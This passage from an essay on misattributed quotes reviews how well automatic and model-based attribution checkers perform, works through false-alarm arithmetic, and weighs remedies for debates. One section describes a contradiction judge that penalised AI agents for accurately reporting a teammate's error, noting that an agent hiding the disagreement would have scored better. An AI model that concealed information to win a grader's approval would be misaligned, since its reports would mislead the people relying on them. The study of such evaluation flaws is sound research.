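The hearer should judge the two halves separately, so that a failure shows whether the mistake is about who holds the view or about whether the author endorses it. When the author holds the view, as in Scalia's case, one half is enough. This wording is untested, and annotators would probably take longer to apply it because they would have to find the author's reply as well as the view.

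Naming who holds the view would also guard against dropped attributions, like those in the audit of news answers. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) calls this "attribution drift" and gives the example of concerns quoted in a news article that the model stated without attribution.

### How well automatic checkers perform

Most automatic checkers test whether a source supports a claim, which is simpler than determining whose view a quote states. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven sets of claims that people had already labelled as supported or not. GPT-3.5, given extra training on this task, reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%. GPT-4, without that training, scored 73% on some of the sets and 79% on the others.

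The researchers also examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made without the extra training. Two-thirds came from overlooking details or failing to draw simple inferences. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen a whole web page while the model had only an extract. In those cases the model may have judged correctly from the extract, like a reader who sees only three sentences of the Mill Street column.

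Newer tests show that a checker's score on one kind of text is a poor guide to its score on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers. They used a measure called AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so that guessing scores 0.5. The table shows three of the eight:

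| Scorer | Short factual answers | Long explanatory answers |
|---|---|---|
| A general entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| MiniCheck, built for checking support | 0.88 | 0.85 |

BERTScore and ROUGE both measure similarity, so a claim can score well by repeating an objection that the source rejects. BERTScore's good result on long answers therefore doesn't show that it can detect rejected views.

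In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than most of the scorers (AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92), but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. Ding and colleagues also had Opus and GPT-5.4 label 160 items independently. The two models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83), but agreed much less with the human labels (about 0.47). A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first one is right.

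Of these tests, the one in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the problem of misattributed views. The researchers took a long report with citations and altered about 60% of its claims, sometimes by crediting something to the wrong person or organisation. Eight models then checked 624 pairs of claims and citations. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, a group that included the wrong credits. Their more common mistake was to reject good citations, which they did between 18% and 47% of the time. Cheaper models did about as well as expensive ones at judging whether a citation supported its claim.

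A rejected view is probably harder to spot than a changed name, because the words in the claim match the words in the source. Leung and colleagues' prompt has a model check whether the specific facts and claims are "present in the URL content", which a rejected view is. The model must also check for contradictions, so it could still get the answer right if it read as far as the author's reply.

Model checkers can be more lenient than human ones. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with a model 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported them. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was more lenient. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%.

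Other recent results are in the same range. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, got 71% of its four-way verdicts on support right. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores from 69 to about 84 for several checkers on one benchmark. The paper's own checker also sorts the errors it finds into six types, including exaggerated numbers, flipped negations and swapped names. None of these types covers a real view credited to the wrong holder.

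Trained people can agree well on this kind of task. In *GANDR* (2026), a system for checking legal answers, two law-trained annotators chose the same label out of four 88.5% of the time. The researchers name negative claims as a known weak spot, since there may be no passage to cite for them. "The court never accepted this argument" could be such a claim if the court didn't discuss the argument.

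None of these tests reports a separate score for views that the source states and rejects, so we can't tell from them how many a checker would catch.

### A contradiction judge that blamed accurate reports

A checker can also make the opposite mistake and blame the writer for someone else's error that the writer accurately reported. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) found this mistake in his own earlier work.

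In the experiment, three AI agents planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The agents could see all of one another's messages in some trials and none in others. Another model, the contradiction judge, then compared each message with six facts about the trip and flagged any statement that contradicted them.

When agents saw everything, the rate of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. But a contradiction judge would flag even a message that correctly reports a conflict, such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Rodrigues's first interpretation, that the booking agent's error was spreading to its teammates, therefore doesn't follow from the rise alone.

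To find out which it was, Rodrigues had three models from different companies label every fact in 1,832 saved messages. They recorded whether the message asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, asserted the correct value, or didn't mention the fact. For the main comparison, the rates were:

| | Agents saw no messages | Agents saw all messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted a wrong value | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
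| Only attributed one | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Either | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

The whole increase came from reports of someone else's claim. The models labelled 49 of the 50 messages from teammates who had seen the wrong destination as attributing it to another source, and none as asserting it. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that the error had spread, which he had also made in a June 2026 preprint.

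Rodrigues sets out the limits of this evidence. No person has yet checked the labels, and only ten trials let agents see everything. The prompts told agents to point out conflicts, though a later run without that instruction still produced more reports of wrong values. In later trials, which Claude models labelled, assertions of wrong values fell by 0.051 when two models had to agree on a label, but rose by 0.016 when one was enough. When the agents ran on a different model, 2 of 40 messages from teammates asserted the wrong destination. So some errors may have spread, but far fewer than the first analysis suggested.

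Both mistakes come from treating a view someone reports as one they hold. In a debate, this gives a misleading quote undeserved credit. In Rodrigues's experiment, it led to agents being blamed for accurate reports, and an agent that hid the disagreement would have scored better.

A tool that flagged every quote of a rejected view would flag even lawyers who wrote that the defendants in *Jones v. Goodman* had argued for substantial compliance and lost. So a checker needs to compare the record with what the person quoting claimed.

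### Why half the warnings can be wrong

Even a good checker will raise many false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose that people offer 1,000 quotes as their authors' own views, and that 50 of them actually state views the authors reject. A checker catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 4% of the other 950:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a rejected view | 40 | 10 | 50 |
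| Doesn't | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 78 flags (51%) are right. The checker still helps a lot, because someone who relied only on unflagged quotes would be misled by 10 of the 922 (about 1.1%) instead of 5%.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The checker judges 952 of the 1,000 quotes correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would judge 950 correctly. Better measures for comparing checkers are the share of rejected views they catch and the share of sound quotes they wrongly flag.

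More generally, if a share p of quotes state rejected views, and the checker catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

With the same checker (c = 80%, f = 4%), the result depends heavily on p:

| Quotes stating rejected views, per 1,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 17% | 2 |
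| 50 | 78 | 51% | 10 |
| 200 | 192 | 83% | 40 |
| 500 | 420 | 95% | 100 |

The last row resembles AttributionBench, in which Li and colleagues gave each test set equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. On a balanced test like that, 5% of this checker's flags would be wrong, compared with nearly half on the 1,000 quotes above.

Nobody knows how often a quote states a view that the quoted writer rejects. In the German newspaper columns, 8.3% of segments stated an opposing view, but people don't pick quotes at random. A debater with a weak case has a reason to look for such passages, so they could be much more common among quotes used in debates than in ordinary writing.

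The 4% may also be too low. Leung and colleagues measured strictness on a different task, but if a checker wrongly flagged sound quotes at even the lowest rate they found, 18%, it would flag 171 of the 950. Only 19% of its flags would then be right.

Misses are harder to measure than false alarms. Reading the 78 flagged quotes in context would show which flags were wrong. But a random sample of 100 of the 922 unflagged quotes would have about a one-in-three chance of including none of the ten misses.

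### Comparing remedies

Checkers and debate organisers can do several things about misleading quotes, and the remedies differ a good deal in cost:

| Remedy | Cost | When it works best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show more context | A few more sentences to read per quote | The reply follows soon after the view | The reply is pages away, or the extra sentences only repeat the objection |
| Let an opponent extend a quote | Some of the opponent's attention and the debate judge's time | The opponent knows the text well | The opponent misses the problem or can't respond in time |
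| Label the holder and the type of opinion | One pass through each source, then almost nothing per quote | Headings show who is speaking | The label is wrong, or says nothing about endorsement |
| Read the whole source | Minutes to hours per quote | The quote matters enough to justify it | The reader makes a mistake, or the text is ambiguous |

Showing more context is the simplest change, but a fixed number of sentences is a crude way to do it. Three sentences didn't help in the Mill Street column. It would be better to show the nearest heading and everything from the cue to the reply, if the program can find them.

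The right to extend a quote would let a debater have the program print the text just before or after a sentence the opponent quoted, marked as continuous with the quote. The debate judge would then see that "Defendants' arguments are not well taken" follows the defendants' arguments. The extension shouldn't count towards the word limit of the debater who requests it, because the reply to a quoted view may be far from the quote. Debaters should also be able to request an extension after the last round, so that they can respond to quotes made in that round.

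A dishonest opponent could abuse the rule by extending a fair quote just far enough to include the next objection the author discusses, so that she seems to change her mind. Both sides should therefore be able to extend any quote. No experiment seems to have tested such a rule.

Court opinions are especially easy to label, because a program can copy "dissent" from the heading to every passage in a dissent. That label would have exposed the problem in Fudge's brief immediately. Labelling whose view each passage states within an opinion or essay is much harder, because it depends on how much of the text each attribution covers. A wrong label could also do more harm than none, since people may trust it as they trust the "verified" tag.

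Reading the whole source is the most reliable check, but the time it takes adds up quickly. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that a difficult claim in a long research report can take hours to check, and one report may contain hundreds of claims. Annotators were often slower and made more mistakes just outside their own speciality, even when they had a PhD in a neighbouring one.

It makes sense to read the full source only when a quicker check has flagged the quote. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators took 264 seconds per news summary. At that rate, reading all 1,000 sources would take about 73 hours, while reading only the 78 flagged ones would take under six. Models are cheap enough to do the first check, since Rodrigues's 5,757 labelling calls cost $2.71 in total, though his messages were much shorter than most essays or court opinions.

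This plan would still miss the ten rejected views that the checker didn't flag. If a decision depends heavily on one quote, someone should read the source whether or not the checker flagged the quote. Even that won't always settle whose view the quote states. A careful reader of Turing's whole paper might still have to record his endorsement of the evidence for telepathy as unclear.
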